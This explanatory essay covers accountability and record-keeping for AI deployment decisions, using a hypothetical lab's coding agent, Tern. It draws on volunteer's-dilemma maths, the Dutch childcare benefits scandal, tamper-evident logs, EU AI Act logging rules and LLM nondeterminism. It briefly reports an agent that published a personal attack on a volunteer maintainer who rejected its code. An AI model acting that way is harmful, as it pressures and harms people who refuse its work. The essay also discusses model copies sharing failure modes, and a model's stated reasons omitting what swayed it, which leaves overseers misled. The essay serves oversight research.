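Each of n reviewers decides whether to investigate without knowing what the others will do. A reviewer who investigates loses c. If at least one person investigates, everybody gains b, which is greater than c. If nobody does, nobody gains anything.

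Let q be the chance that any given reviewer does nothing. A reviewer who investigates gets b − c for certain. A reviewer who does nothing gets b only if at least one of the n − 1 others investigates, which has a probability of 1 − q^(n−1). If everybody behaves alike and chooses at random, the two options must be equally attractive, because otherwise everyone would prefer the better one:

b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1))

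It follows that q^(n−1) = c/b, so q is (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that all n reviewers do nothing is q^n, or

(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

A single reviewer would always investigate, because what each person gains (b) is greater than the burden of the weekend's work (c). If c/b is 0.25, the results for larger groups are as follows.

| Reviewers | Chance that each investigates | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
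| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody investigates rises towards 25 per cent, so hiring more reviewers would make Larkfield less likely to find out what was wrong with the test.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that reviewers cannot talk to one another, all stand to gain and lose the same amounts, and care about nothing else. It also assumes that they know how many colleagues they have and that one investigation achieves as much as several. Real reviewers can settle who will check the test by asking one another, so the model fits people who read files separately better than it fits a group that meets.

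Experiments support only part of the volunteer's dilemma model. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts. But large groups ended up with no volunteer less often than small ones, the opposite of the prediction. *Yes, I'll Do it*, an experiment with groups of three to about 100 people, found that willingness to volunteer did not fall steadily as groups grew.

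A more realistic test contradicted the model more strongly. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 people through an online marketplace to rate comments for hate speech. After the paid job, the workers could volunteer to rate 30 more comments, and everyone in a team received a bonus of €0.90 if at least one member did. Between 51 and 55 per cent volunteered, whether the team had three members, 30 or 300. At that rate, about one in ten teams of three would have no volunteer, compared with almost none of the teams of 30.

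Group size did matter in a further experiment, in which Hillenbrand and colleagues made it clear to workers that the extra ratings served no purpose beyond the payment. They suggest that people who see a point in a task think less about whether somebody else will do it. If so, diffusion of responsibility and routine approval could reinforce each other. A reviewer who has come to regard the files as a formality is in much the same position as those workers.

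These workers also had an advantage over reviewers because someone had asked each of them directly to do a clearly defined task. Nobody at Larkfield asked five reviewers whether they would check how long the tests of Tern had lasted. A reviewer has to notice that a result deserves investigation before deciding whether to volunteer, and none of these experiments measured that first step.

### Extra checks that fail together

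Companies often respond to an accident by adding another layer of review. Enough independent checks would make almost any process look safe. If five such checks each miss 20 per cent of defects, only 0.2^5, or about 0.03 per cent, get past all five.

The calculation fails if the checks depend on the same information. Suppose that with one defective product in ten, all five reviewers rely on the same faulty report and therefore all miss the defect. The group then misses

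0.1 + (0.9 × 0.0003)

of the defects, or about 10 per cent, which is around 300 times as many. Five more reviewers who read the same report would leave the figure at about 10 per cent. Two reviewers who each missed 20 per cent but had no source of error in common would together miss only 4 per cent. Larkfield would do better to give two people the original test results than to give ten people the summary.

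The political scientist Scott Sagan raised a similar concern about guards at nuclear plants in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American plants deployed more security forces, and experts urged Congress to add more. Sagan warned that each extra guard is one more person who might help a thief from the inside. Guards may also shirk because they trust their colleagues to stay alert, and people who feel well protected may take more risks.

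Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of these three concerns. Failures that affected every guard at once could make a larger force less secure. Shirking mainly wasted effort, although it made those shared failures worse, while greater risk-taking did not make the system backfire. A simulation can show only what follows from its assumptions, but simple arithmetic supports this simulation's result on shirking. If one careful reviewer misses 20 per cent of defects, five careless reviewers who make mistakes independently would do worse together only if each missed more than 72 per cent.

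More checks can still be worth having, and Sagan did not claim otherwise, but it matters how they could fail together. At Larkfield, the product team might skip some tests because it trusts the review group to catch problems, while the review group skips some checks because it assumes the product team ran those tests.

Language models create a new version of the problem. A company can have five copies of one model read every file at little cost, but Singhal points out that the copies share the same defects. Wording that misleads one copy will probably mislead the other four, so their unanimous approval is closer to one check than to five. Models from different companies would be better, though they may share some weaknesses if their makers trained them on similar text.

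### Whether accountability can be impossible

Nguyen and colleagues argue that accountability is sometimes impossible. They turned their 20 warning conditions into questions an organisation can ask about its own systems, such as whether the person formally responsible has the authority to intervene.

One argument compares being accountable with being a company director. An institution has to appoint a director, and the person appointed has to be able to do the job, so knowing a lot about business is not enough. Accountability likewise has to be given to someone who can bear it. An AI agent cannot experience punishment or remorse, so a company would achieve nothing by declaring its agent responsible.

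This argument is convincing about the agent but less so about the arrangement around it. In the OpenClaw incident, a volunteer maintainer of a widely used programming library rejected code that an agent had submitted. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on the volunteer. For more than a week, nobody could identify the agent's operator. The agent had an operator all along, but the volunteer had no record that led to that person. A registration requirement might have let the volunteer find the operator in an hour.

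Nguyen and colleagues allow for this reply. They say that accountability is out of reach only while an arrangement stays as it is, and they rank the obstacles to it by difficulty. Confusion over who is responsible within one organisation is among the easiest, and they think a clear allocation of duties and good tracking can solve it. Cases where only a machine could be held responsible are among the hardest. Even then, a law can make a person or company liable regardless of fault, or forbid the deployment.

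Understood this way, the claim is almost true by definition. If nobody in an arrangement can answer for a decision, nobody will until somebody changes the arrangement. The warning is still useful, because organisations often respond to the lack of an answerable person by adding documents and training. Larkfield could write a 50-page policy on who should be consulted about Tern and still have nobody who must explain its release.

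Responsibility is hardest to assign when agents start other agents. Suppose a customer asks Tern to fix a program, Tern starts ten agents, each of those starts ten more, and one of the last hundred damages a stranger's computer. The chain may have grown too fast for anyone to follow, but it began with a customer who gave an instruction and a company that allowed Tern to start other agents. One of them could still be held liable, though that could be unfair if neither could have foreseen the damage.

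The evidence for the 20 conditions is uneven. Nguyen and colleagues collected their 27 interviews for a broader project, so they did not design the questions to test this idea, and one researcher coded all the transcripts. They found 48 passages about responsibility spread across an organisation, but only six about people who are formally responsible but lack the authority to act. These counts do not show how common either problem is in practice. The second problem is worth studying more closely because it determines whether the most popular remedy works.

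### A named owner with matching authority

The most popular remedy is to name one person who answers for a decision. The volunteer's dilemma helps explain why this might work. The game has an equilibrium in which everybody chooses at random, but it also has equilibria in which one particular person always investigates and nobody else does. Naming an owner tells everyone who that person is. The owner knows that the others will not act and, since b is greater than c, prefers to investigate.

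By the same reasoning, the other reviewers stop looking once a case has an owner, so nobody investigates if the owner is ill, overworked or incompetent. With the earlier figures, an owner who left more than 18 per cent of cases uninvestigated would do worse than five reviewers with no assignments. A company should therefore also name a deputy and check that the owner has done the work.

The best direct evidence comes from Meta, where engineers must review one another's software changes. Authors often sent their changes to a whole team, and in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) suspected that each member was leaving the review to the others. In a randomised trial covering 12,500 authors, they had the review software assign one person to such a change, picked at random from the three reviewers it rated most suitable. Changes spent 11.6 per cent less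 time in review, and the researchers found no sign that reviewers were rushing.

This is a large trial in a real workplace, which makes it more persuasive than the games. But it measured speed, and Rigby and colleagues did not report whether the named reviewers found more defects. Some of the gain in speed may have come from assigning someone who knew the code well. For a release decision, a faster review matters much less than whether the reviewer notices a missing time limit.

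Larkfield needs to make more than one named person responsible. The head of product should answer for the plan to release Tern, and each major piece of evidence, such as the network tests or the monitoring design, should have one reviewer who answers for having read it. The chair could answer for whether the pieces fit together. Then, if nobody has read the network tests by the day of the vote, everyone can see whose job it was while there is still time to read them.

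Britain's Senior Managers regime legally requires each senior manager at a bank or other financial firm to have a written statement of the areas they answer for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, regulators can act against the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regulators have to show that the manager fell short, so a manager who took sensible precautions should be safe even if something went wrong.

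In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not get into their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined the bank's former chief information officer for failing to make sure that TSB supervised its supplier properly. The bank also paid a fine, so holding an individual responsible did not excuse the organisation. The individual fine shows that a regulator could find somebody to hold responsible, but not that banks became more careful. To learn that, researchers would have to compare how banks behaved with and without rules that make individuals accountable.

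The regime also shows that naming people can become expensive. In October 2026 the regulators proposed to end a separate requirement that firms certify less senior staff as fit for their jobs. About 139,000 people perform these roles, and the Financial Conduct Authority, one of the regulators, expects the change to save firms £229.9 million a year, according to *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (EconoTimes, 2026). Fewer senior managers would also need the regulators' approval, according to *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul* (Recamara, 2026).

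Under the proposals, firms could appoint people to some senior roles by notifying the regulator. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned that this could let in unsuitable people. They may be right, since a firm that wants someone compliant in the role is unlikely to screen that person out. Cutting the long list of certified staff is easier to defend. If an AI company named an owner for every small change to Tern, it would have hundreds of owners, and signing for a product would soon mean very little.

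The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, divides responsibility for managing risks among several roles. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter commit to specify who is responsible for the most serious risks from their models, who supports and monitors those people, who oversees the process at board level, and who checks that it works. The executive in charge of monitoring must not also be responsible for activities that may create the risks, such as research or product development. The company must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power.

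Separating these roles makes capture less likely, but each person may assume that another has dealt with a problem. Writing down who is responsible for what helps only if the document also says who decides when they disagree. OpenAI signed the code, and in July 2026 it reportedly put one executive in charge of both research and safety. That arrangement would be hard to reconcile with the code if the executive also did the monitoring, but OpenAI could have given that job to someone else.

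The person who owns a decision can act only on what they hear, and in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident some warnings never reached the people leading the response. Larkfield could partly fix this by letting any employee write directly to the decision's owner and requiring a reply. The owner might receive many trivial messages, but could no longer say that nobody had told them.

Every named owner is also a potential scapegoat. A company that wants to protect its executives can name as owner a middle manager who has no control over budgets or launch dates, then dismiss that person after an accident. The company would have deliberately created a moral crumple zone. The EU's AI Act tries to prevent a version of this in systems it classes as high-risk. Singhal notes that organisations using those systems must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it.

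Fear of being scapegoated can also distort an owner's decisions. Suppose the head of product gains 1 from a successful launch and loses 10 if the product does harm, whatever precautions the team took. That owner will approve only products whose chance of harm is below one in 11, even when the harm would be small and the benefit to customers large. If the company punishes owners only for failing to take reasonable steps, as the British rules do, a careful owner can approve a useful product that carries some risk without expecting to be punished if it does harm.

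The owner's powers should appear in the same document as their duties. If the head of product answers for Tern but the chief executive has promised it to customers on 14 May and will not move the date, the chief executive is making the decision and should sign for it. Investigators can check afterwards whether an owner had real authority by finding out whether that person ever tried to delay a launch, order another test or refuse a product, and what happened.

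## What must be recorded for a decision to be reconstructed

In the week after the launch, anyone at Larkfield could ask around and find out whether the head of product had tried to delay Tern. Two years later, the head of product may work elsewhere, the testers may disagree about what they found, and a newer model will have replaced Tern. An investigator then depends on what people wrote down and what the computers stored.

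### What the system did, what people knew, and why they decided

After the attack on the hospital supplier, the investigator has to establish what Tern did, what the reviewers knew and decided, and why they decided it. A company can have an excellent record of one of these and no record of the other two.

The investigator needs a log to establish what Tern did. A log is a list of events that software writes automatically as they happen. It would contain the attacker's instructions, the commands Tern ran, the time of each, and the exact build of Tern in use. It would contain nothing about the review group, so the investigator also needs records of what the members knew: the file as it stood on the day of the vote, the times at which each member opened it, their questions and their votes.

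Even these would not explain why the members approved the limited release. Five people who had all read that Tern solved eleven tasks might have approved it because they trusted the identity checks, or because they expected a rival to release something worse. To find out which, the investigator needs the reasons the members wrote down at the time. Explanations given after an accident are less reliable, because the people giving them know how the decision turned out and usually have something to lose.

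AEPROSER's *Response to Consultation*, which the Spanish outsourcing association sent to the Financial Stability Board, distinguishes explaining a model from reconstructing a decision. Companies often treat the first as if it covered the second. A bank may understand how its credit model weighs income and still be unable to show who approved a particular refusal, or on what evidence. Equally, a complete log may leave the model's behaviour unexplained if the explanation the model generated does not reflect how it produced its output.

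### Reviewability, stage by stage

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) sets out what organisations should consider recording when software makes or supports decisions about people. The idea comes from English administrative law. A court reviewing an official's decision usually asks whether the official reached it properly, for example by considering everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, rather than whether it was right. Judges can check that without knowing how the official's mind works, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that reviewers can check much of an automated decision without understanding how the model works internally.

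The framework starts with commissioning, before any software exists. A bank that wants software to recommend which loan applicants to refuse should record what problem it wants to solve, who assessed the risks, and what it agreed with its supplier, including whether it may inspect the supplier's work. Leaving out the terms of inspection can harm the people affected. In one Australian case, an applicant could not find out how a system calculated rental subsidies because the system belonged to an outside company that treated the method as its property.

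During model building, the bank's developers choose and prepare data, then train and test the model. Many of the important choices at this stage look technical. For example, to predict who is a bad borrower, the developers have to pick something measurable to stand for that, perhaps a missed payment in the first year. Cobbe and colleagues say developers should record these substitutes, the reasons for them, and the methods they tried and dropped.

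The record would also include the developers' definition of fairness. Critics of an American model for predicting reoffending found that, among defendants who committed no further crime, it had rated black defendants as medium or high risk at more than double the rate for white defendants. The developers replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. In practice, no model could meet both standards in that situation, so a later reviewer needs to know who chose between them.

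The decision-making stage covers deployment, everyday use and consequences. For each applicant, the bank would record the model's inputs and outputs, what the loan officer saw and did, and what happened next. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually occurred because practice often departs from written procedure. For example, the bank's manual may require officers to study every recommended refusal, while timestamps in the log show that they confirm one every few seconds.

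Finally, at the investigation stage, the bank records who audited the system, what they found, what the bank changed as a result, and which documents it disclosed and to whom.

Cobbe and colleagues want records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate to the need and understandable to the people who will judge them. Organisations need not store everything, and too many documents can hide a problem as well as too few. A lopsided record can also mislead. If the bank logs every step of the model but nothing about its loan officers, an investigator will tend to find the fault in the model. Some gaps are unintentional, for example when nobody realised that a procurement meeting would matter three years later.

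The framework is a well-argued list of things to consider, but Cobbe and colleagues did not test whether organisations that follow it can reconstruct more of their decisions. It also suits a bank's loan decisions better than a lab's release decision, which is made once and depends mostly on a meeting. Larkfield would have to add a step to the framework, between building Tern and putting it to use, to cover its review group's deliberation.

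### What organisations keep in practice

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about practice. In this paper, "capture" means reorganising work so that computers can track it, not control of a body by the people it reviews. The researchers used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, to recruit 400 people with software development experience, and screened them for experience of working with or managing algorithmic systems. The first 100 who qualified, from 21 countries, completed the full survey.

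Of the 100 respondents, 87 said that their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, and 47 said that it still kept some records by hand. The most common purposes were monitoring or improving the system's performance (74) and checking that it worked or finding faults (65). Only 31 mentioned legal or regulatory compliance. Records kept to fix software will mostly help an investigator establish what the system did.

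Only 15 respondents thought that their organisation failed to record something it should or would like to. Other gaps may have gone unnoticed, because people tend to discover a missing document when somebody asks for it, and only 11 respondents reported that anyone outside had queried or challenged the records.

Fifty respondents reported that record-keeping had led to positive changes in their organisation, such as better compliance. But 23 said that employees had resisted it or tried to evade it. One respondent had seen colleagues alter information in bulk to meet their performance targets, then change it back once the audit was over.

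The survey relies on self-reports from people who mostly have five years' experience or less and may not know what records their directors keep. It did not ask anyone to reconstruct an old decision, which would have been a much harder test. The reports of evasion seem more reliable than the reports of satisfaction, since respondents had little reason to invent evasion.

### A record for the Tern decision

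Larkfield's group could have written the following before the limited release of Tern.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal and version | Offer Tern, build 412, to all paying customers on 14 May |
| Decision | The group refuses the general release and approves a release to 200 customers |
| Evidence seen | Network tests of build 412 (4 of 40 tasks solved with an hour each, 11 of 40 with a day each); design of the identity checks; monitoring plan; trial users' complaints |
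| Evidence requested but missing | A staged attack to test the monitoring, which the engineers cannot run before June |
| Alternatives | General release; delay until July; release without network access |
| Reasons | Eleven tasks is above the level at which policy requires extra safeguards. We can watch 200 known customers closely, and the flaws they will repair justify the remaining risk |
| Dissent | No votes against. One member wanted to start with 50 customers because nobody has tested the monitoring |
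| Conditions | The company checks every customer's identity; monitoring runs from the first day; approval lapses if any build solves more than 15 of the 40 tasks |
| Owner | The head of product, by name, for the plan; one named reviewer each for the network tests and the monitoring |
| Review date | 14 July |

By the time of the attack in August, Larkfield has updated Tern every week, and the current build solves 14 tasks. Without the version number, an investigator who reruns the tests cannot tell whether the group misjudged Tern or Tern improved after the vote. Without the list of evidence seen, a reviewer can later claim never to have received the full-day results, and nobody can show otherwise.

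People are most likely to leave out the line on missing evidence. Without it, the investigator would find no test of the monitoring and conclude that the group never thought of one. In fact the members asked for a test, learned that it would take until June, and went ahead without it. Whether or not the risk was reasonable, they chose to take it, and that calls for a different remedy than if they had never thought of the test.

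The record must also include the alternatives the members considered. A version of Tern without network access, for example, might have been useless to the attacker. If the record omits that option, the investigator can't tell whether the members rejected or overlooked it.

The investigator can use the recorded reasons to check the group's thinking against events. The members assumed that Larkfield could watch 200 customers closely, but on the night of the attack one analyst faced 300 false alerts. Without the reasons, the investigator would know that the approval went wrong but not where. One of the five members had also doubted the part that failed and is the first person to interview, but if that dissent had not been recorded, all five would look equally confident.

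If the record leaves out the conditions of approval, it would be hard to tell a bad approval from a good one whose conditions the product team ignored, for instance by switching on the monitoring three days late. If it leaves out the owner's name, the directors are again left with many people who each contributed a little. Without a review date, nobody can be shown to have missed the review. With 14 July in the record, the investigator can ask whether the engineers ran the staged attack in June and whether the group met to discuss it.

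Such a record contains the reasons people were willing to sign, which may not be their real ones. A member who approved Tern to protect a bonus will not write that down. But an investigator can still compare a signed reason with e-mails and test results from the same week, and a false reason is easier to expose than one that was never recorded.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of the childcare costs of about 583,000 households. Its benefits office, a branch of the tax administration, wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and in some cases demanded thousands of euros back. Several official bodies investigated. The national ombudsman found in 2017 that the office's approach was disproportionately harsh, and an advisory committee later concluded that the office had deliberately overstepped the limits of enforcement.

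*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), is the most useful on selection because it distinguishes what the software did from what staff did. A risk-classification model automatically selected childcare benefit applications for employees to examine, and one of its indicators used the applicant's nationality. Officials also used nationality when they investigated suspected organised fraud. The authority found both practices discriminatory.

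The office used the model to help choose whom to check, but officials decided how harshly to treat the parents. They were under political pressure to fight fraud, and that pressure had grown since 2011. Investigators could not have learned why officials were so harsh from even a perfect log of the model, and a fairer model would not have removed the harshness.

The office could not show that it had needed nationality for either purpose. For the model, the authority concluded that a less intrusive method would have been possible. A line for alternatives in the record might have exposed this early, because somebody would have had to write down what else would work. An office determined to use nationality could have filled in the line badly, but the authority would then have had a named person and a stated reason to question.

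In July 2017 the tax administration told the authority in writing that it held no data on the dual nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office admitted that this was partly wrong and incomplete. The authority made four written demands for information, visited the office twice, took statements from current and former staff, and inspected the systems itself. This shows that the office could not give a correct account of its own selection when the authority first asked, though it doesn't prove that nobody ever wrote down the reasons for using nationality.

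Related cases give more direct evidence that the reasons for decisions were lost. When the consultancy PwC examined another process for screening taxpayers, it could not reconstruct how far officials had followed the written instructions and used the offender profile. The surviving manuals described only what officials were supposed to do.

Another risk tool ran from 1998 to 2018. According to *Effecten RAM-spreadsheets met een selectie op nationaliteit en postcode* (2026), the accounting firm KPMG found that 14 of its spreadsheets selected people by nationality and 35 by postcode. A spreadsheet can show which people an official selected without showing why, and nobody can count the spreadsheets that staff deleted.

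The gaps in the records hurt the parents first, because a parent has almost no way of proving why an official opened a file. *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, a summary from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, describes how dozens of parents asked for a ruling on whether the office had discriminated against them.

Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reported that the institute's investigation had found parents of foreign origin eight times as likely to come under suspicion of fraud. As a result, Nextens reported, the tax administration would now have to prove in each complaint that it had not discriminated. The government objected that the statistics might not fully account for who applies for benefits. Even if the government is right, an office that has not recorded its reason for each selection will struggle to defend the selections that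 were sound.

The fines were small compared with the harm. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens fined the finance minister €2.75 million over the use of nationality (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). It imposed another fine of €3.7 million for a separate blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which affected only some of the same parents, according to DutchNews (*Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist*, 2022).

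The problem may persist. Bits of Freedom's *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) reports that the authority found about half of the tax administration's selection algorithms unsubstantiated. Bits of Freedom campaigns for digital rights, and the tax administration considers the conclusion exaggerated.

### Logs that reveal tampering

A record is of little use if the people it embarrasses can quietly rewrite it. One protection is a log in which each entry includes a hash of the previous one. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, and changing a single character of the text almost certainly changes the string. The software computes the hash of entry n from the entry and the hash before it:

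h(n) = H(entry n, h(n − 1))

In a toy example, each hash is the last two digits of 7 × (previous hash + entry), starting from 0. Larkfield logs the 4 tasks that Tern solved with an hour for each, the 11 it solved with a day for each, and the 200 customers in the limited release. Somebody later changes the 11 to a 9.

| Original entry | Original hash | Altered entry | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|
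| 4 | 28 | 4 | 28 |
| 11 | 73 | 9 | 59 |
| 200 | 11 | 200 | 13 |

If the culprit changes only the entry, anyone who repeats the sum gets 59 where the log has 73. A culprit with full control of the log can also recompute every later hash so that all the sums are correct. The last hash then changes from 11 to 13, but only someone with an outside copy of the original hash would notice. Larkfield should therefore send the latest hash every day to its auditor or to someone outside the company. The copy also reveals when entries have been cut off the end, since the shortened log would otherwise look complete.

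(The toy is easy to cheat, since an entry of 111 gives the same hash as 11. A sound real hash function makes such a substitute practically impossible to find.)

A log like this would have kept a record of the alterations, made before and after the audit, that one of Chappidi and colleagues' respondents described. But it protects only what people enter. If a tester types 4 when Tern solved 11, the software will protect the false figure, and if nobody logs the full-day test, the sums will still be correct.

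To find omissions, an auditor has to compare the log with records that the people who keep the log do not control. The full-day test took 960 hours of machine time. If the computing bill includes those hours but the log lists only the 40 hours of short tests, the auditor knows to ask what the unlogged hours were used for. The auditor can also compare the number of products launched with the number of decision records.

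### What EU law requires, and from when

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems classed as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. The requirements are most specific for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

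Article 19 requires the company that provides a high-risk system to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep their logs longer if the system's purpose calls for it, though data protection law may provide otherwise. Article 18 requires the provider to keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

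These duties do not apply yet. For many high-risk systems, they were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| High-risk systems | Duties now apply from |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

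The duties apply to a system already on the market before its compliance date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law, did not change the wording of the four articles. It lets the Commission limit some duties for AI in products where other safety laws protect people equally well, and lets smaller companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation.

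Six months is short for an investigation. In the Dutch case, 21 months passed between the tax administration's incorrect letter and its correction, and some of the disputed selections were years older. A user who kept logs for only the required six months would have deleted nearly everything relevant by then. The AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act, will be able to order companies under its supervision to preserve data and documents, but only once it knows that something is wrong.

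The Act also covers only some of the decisions an accountability body makes. A coding agent such as Tern would not normally count as high-risk, and no one could learn from a log of its commands why the review group approved it. The technical documentation must include the main design choices and the reasons for them, which is closer to what the Dutch regulator needed.

A written retention policy is not enough either. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many mid-sized companies cannot prove that their retention rules cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. Larkfield could test its own record-keeping in an afternoon by asking an employee to produce the records of one decision from the previous year.

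### Reasons to record less

Privacy is the best reason to record less. A full log of Tern's work would include customers' unpublished code, and a full record of a benefits decision includes a family's finances. The Dutch benefits office broke the law partly by holding data on dual nationality that it did not need. Yet deleting such data can hide discrimination. Chappidi and colleagues mention a British police force whose face recognition system deleted the images of people it did not recognise. The deletion protected their privacy but made it harder to check whether the system worked equally well for everyone.

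A company can reduce the conflict by storing sensitive data outside the main log for a fixed period and recording who looks at it. If the log contains only a hash of the data combined with a random secret, so that nobody can guess the contents, the company can later delete the data without breaking the chain.

Records about a system also contain information about the people who work on it. In the survey, 47 respondents said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one complained of an "Orwellian feeling". A reviewer who expects the decision record to be used in a pay discussion will write it with their manager in mind. Larkfield could forbid managers to use decision records in pay discussions.

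Keeping decision records is less of a burden than storing everything. Detailed logging can slow a system down, and some mobile apps produce gigabytes of audit data within minutes. A table like the one for Tern takes perhaps half an hour to write. For 500 proposals a year, that is 250 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time. Larkfield could cut this sharply by writing full tables only for its 30 riskiest proposals and giving each of the others one line with the version, verdict and owner.

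Legal exposure may be the strongest motive, although companies seldom advertise it. A note that one member doubted the monitoring is a gift to the hospital supplier's lawyers. But a good record can also protect the company. Suppose Larkfield would pay 10 in a lawsuit if its records showed careless reviewers, nothing if they showed careful ones, and 5 on average if it had no records. If c is the chance that its reviewers were careful, keeping records costs it

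10 × (1 − c)

on average. This is less than 5 only if c is above one half. A company that expects its reviewers to be careful 80 per cent of the time would pay 2 with records and 5 without them. One that expects 30 per cent would pay 7 with records, and so has a reason not to keep any. The companies whose decisions most need investigating would have the least to investigate.

A court or regulator can change this by holding missing records against the company. If Larkfield had to pay 10 whenever it could not show that its reviewers took care, records would be worth keeping at any value of c above zero. The Dutch tax administration now faces a burden of this kind, but the burden came too late to affect what officials wrote down. The rule can improve record-keeping only if organisations know about it before they make their decisions.

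Members may also speak less freely if they expect outsiders to read the minutes. Someone who would say "this could shut down a hospital" in a private conversation may instead ask whether the team is comfortable with the residual risk. Some companies have lawyers run sensitive reviews because the law often protects requests for legal advice from disclosure, but this protection can also keep the record from a later investigator.

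Larkfield could record only the fields in the table, not the conversation, and have each member check their own dissent before the chair files it. The investigator would then not learn who persuaded whom, or which worries the members raised and dropped, which is a real loss. But a word-for-word transcript would be worth less if it made everyone afraid to mention the hospital.

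## Why complete logs may still not explain a model's decision

An investigator can question the people who voted on Tern. Larkfield's reviewers also take advice from a language model, and the reasons for that advice are harder to recover, even if the company stores all of the model's inputs and outputs.

In October, after repairing its monitoring, Larkfield wants to offer Tern to 2,000 customers instead of 200. A language model reads the 300-page file and recommends approval, giving the improved monitoring as its reason, and the group approves. In December another customer misuses Tern. The investigator finds that page 212 of the file is an e-mail, not mentioned in the model's answer, in which the chief executive calls the extension a good idea.

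With a good enough log, the investigator can rerun the model and get the same recommendation. To find out what would have changed the recommendation, the investigator also has to run experiments. To know why the model recommended approval, the investigator would have to understand what happened inside it, which a log of its inputs and outputs does not record.

### Running the model again

An exact rerun needs the same weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training, and the same prompt, including any standing instructions that the reviewers never saw. It also needs the same sampling settings, which control how much chance affects the choice of each word. If the model searched Larkfield's files, the investigator needs copies of the documents it retrieved, because the same search may return different ones in December. If it used a tool to count open security alerts, the investigator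 needs October's count.

An investigator may not even know which model answered. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic screened prompts to Claude Fable 5 for subjects such as cybersecurity. In the company's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged prompts. The coding app Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. Such a filter might flag a file about a program that breaks into networks, so an investigator who had only the answer could spend weeks testing the wrong model.

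Even with complete logs, rerunning the model may produce a different answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At a setting called temperature zero, it always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports a test in which researchers asked a large open model from the Qwen family about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

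A model can answer the same prompt differently because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The number of other people using the server can therefore slightly change a token's score. When two tokens are almost tied, that can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text depends on that choice.

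Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that numbers are added in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The fix slows the server down. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building on this work in SGLang, a program that many organisations could use to run their own models.

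The guarantee does not cover new hardware or software versions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) measured how outputs diverge when these change, and proposed calculating with more digits to reduce the divergence. Larkfield would have to keep its old software, and perhaps some old chips, or accept that a rerun in two years will be approximate.

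If Larkfield stored the October answer, an exact rerun that produces the same text in December confirms that the log is genuine and that nothing important is missing from it, but it doesn't show whether the e-mail affected the answer. The main benefit of the rerun is giving the investigator a working copy of the model to experiment on.

The variation between runs is worth measuring. If only 55 of 100 runs on the original file recommend approval, the group relied on something close to a coin toss, and luck is part of the explanation for October's answer.

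### What would have changed the recommendation

The investigator can delete the e-mail on page 212 and run the model again. Suppose the model recommends approval in 92 of 100 runs with the e-mail and in 42 of 100 without it. At least 50 of the 92 approvals, or 54 per cent, depended on the e-mail. October's recommendation probably did too, but the model might have made it anyway.

Deleting one page at a time can miss a cause. If the finance director also praised the extension on page 87, either message might have been enough to produce the decision, and removing only one would change nothing. Deleting pages in pairs could reveal this, but a 300-page file has 44,850 pairs, so the investigator needs some idea of where to look.

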